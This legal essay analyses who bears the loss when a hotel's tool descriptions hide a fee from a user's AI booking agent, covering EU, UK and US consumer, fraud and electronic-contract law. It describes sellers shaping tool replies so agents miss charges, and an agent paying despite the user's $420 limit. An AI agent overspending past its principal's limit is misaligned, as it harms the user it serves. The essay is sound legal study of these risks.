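Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It has applied to most platforms since February 2024. The Act defines an interface as any software, so the ban could well cover a platform's tools. But a hotel that sells only its own rooms is not a platform, and small platforms are exempt. The ban also does not apply to practices already covered by older consumer or data-protection law.

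That older law is more useful to the hotel's guest. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer doesn't have to pay extra charges that the seller failed to disclose before the contract, so the guest wouldn't owe the $25 fee. A consumer can also reclaim the price of a preselected extra, such as the breakfast that defaulted to "yes".

The same directive requires an order button to make clear that pressing it creates a duty to pay. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had booked four hotel rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button with the German words for "complete booking". He never arrived, and the hotel demanded €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether the duty to pay was clear, and left the German court to decide whether these words made it clear. A guest could also object that "Complete the reservation", the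 description of `book_room`, does not make the duty to pay clear. The rule covers a button "or a similar function", so the guest would first have to persuade a court that a tool is a similar function.

The European Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to deal with dark patterns and subscription traps. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it becomes law, so buyers can't rely on it yet.

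### The UK regulators' work in 2026

In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA says that advertised prices should include all unavoidable charges and that businesses must not make it hard for customers to use their rights. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine offenders up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover without going to court first.

Most of the guidance concerns agents that work for sellers, but one example is close to a buyer's agent. In it, a comparison service uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deal that matches a customer's preferences. The CMA expects the results to be accurate and to match the request, and expects the service to disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. The maker of a shopping agent would struggle to argue that it owes its users less.

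According to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the CMA's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. In October, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data and communications used DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) to explain how existing law applies to personal agents. The following month, they wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that launch such agents. The financial regulator has since warned that agents that move money may need its authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

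### Can anyone deceive a machine?

Judges traditionally understood deception as making a person believe something false. A hotel could therefore argue that it deceived nobody, because only software read its tool descriptions and software has no beliefs.

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 avoids this argument. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone believed it. Under section 2(5), the representation can be made to any system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications (with or without human intervention)", which easily covers an AI agent.

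Proving dishonesty would be the hard part. The hotel has to have known that its statement was, or might be, untrue or misleading, so a contractor's careless wording isn't enough. If the hotel stayed silent about the fee, section 3 may apply instead. It covers dishonestly withholding information that the law requires a person to disclose.

By contrast, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a set of model rules that every US state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The Act doesn't address what programs believe, and its official commentary treats such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. That favours the hotel, because the guest can't escape the booking just by blaming the software.

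The same rules let an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's program cancel the result if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The seller can't exclude this right in its terms.

`book_room` gave no such chance because it charged the card before showing the total. But the clause protects individuals, and here the user's program dealt with the hotel's program. Under the commentary, the general law of mistake covers a program's errors. The clause also suits slips, such as ordering ten rooms instead of one, better than it suits hidden fees. It might apply if the user personally confirmed an order thinking it was something else, as could happen with `finalizeCart`.

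When a court does apply the law of mistake to programs, it may look at what the people behind them knew. In 2017 a fault at a Singapore crypto exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the company that had profited sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for that company, because the programmer of its software had not known that the other side was making a mistake. In the hotel's case, its designers' messages and test results would matter because they could show why the fee was moved to the last reply. If the designers moved it because agents then booked more rooms, they knew what agents would misunderstand.

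The EU's test for misleading practices depends on how a practice affects the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. An agent can't be a consumer because a consumer is a human being. Cuvin and colleagues found that agents fall for dark patterns more often than people do. A court that imagined a person reading the tool's replies might therefore conclude that the average consumer would have noticed the trick, although most agents would not.

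Keeping the human consumer as the standard makes more sense than switching to an "average agent", because agents change every few months and a practice could become lawful when a better model came out. The test would be whether the seller's interface was likely to lead a person with an ordinary agent into a purchase that person would otherwise have refused. The directive already considers the consumers a practice reaches, and the first hotel's tools reach people only through their agents.

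### The seller, the agent's maker or the user

Jones feared being "stuck with the bill, not Amazon and not the guy supplying the agent". Today's contracts suggest the fear is reasonable. Digital Royalty reports that the terms of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay with a saved card, disclaim liability for purchases. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, OpenAI's general terms cap what it owes a user at the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' payments. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its liability at $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify it. But contracts can't always override consumer law, and they don't show who ought to pay.

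The argument for making the hotel refund the fee is that it knew about the fee, could have disclosed it in one line, and received the money. A refund only takes back what the hotel gained by not disclosing it. If sellers could keep such gains whenever an agent failed to notice, they would have a reason to study what agents miss.

The agent's maker sold the user a product that was supposed to shop competently. It can protect all its users at once by making the agent compare the quote with the final total, while the user can't inspect or repair the software. The maker can argue that it neither set the fee nor received it. At the banking panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. But if providers also had to pay for every seller's trick, they might let agents buy only from a few large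 shops.

The case for holding the user to the booking is strongest when the hotel behaved honestly. The user chose the agent, set its limits and gained from the convenience. A hotel that holds a room and turns other guests away needs to know that the booking is firm. If users could cancel whenever their agents disappointed them, hotels would have good reason to refuse bookings from agents.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss from an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In this example, that is the hotel. The maker should pay if its agent had the full price before paying and ignored it, and the user should pay only after seeing and accepting that price. The saved records would show which of these happened:

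| Evidence | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing the agent could read before payment mentioned the fee | The hotel |
| The hotel's web page showed people $145 a night while its tools quoted agents $120 | The hotel, with some evidence of intent |
| An earlier reply stated the fee, and the agent ignored it | The agent's maker |
| A checkout for $435 arrived before payment, and the agent paid despite the $420 limit | The agent's maker |
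| The user approved a screen that showed $435 | The user |

The amount also depends on the legal claim. If the hotel has to honour its quote, it owes $75. If a court instead asks where the guest would be without the misleading quote, the loss is $30, because the guest would have paid $405 at the second hotel. By the same test, if the trip fell through on Tuesday and the first hotel refused a refund, the loss is the whole $435, because the second hotel would have returned everything.

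If the agent saved nothing, the user may have only a card statement for $435 and a memory of a lower price. The person who makes a claim usually has to prove it, so the user would probably bear the loss even if the hotel was entirely at fault.
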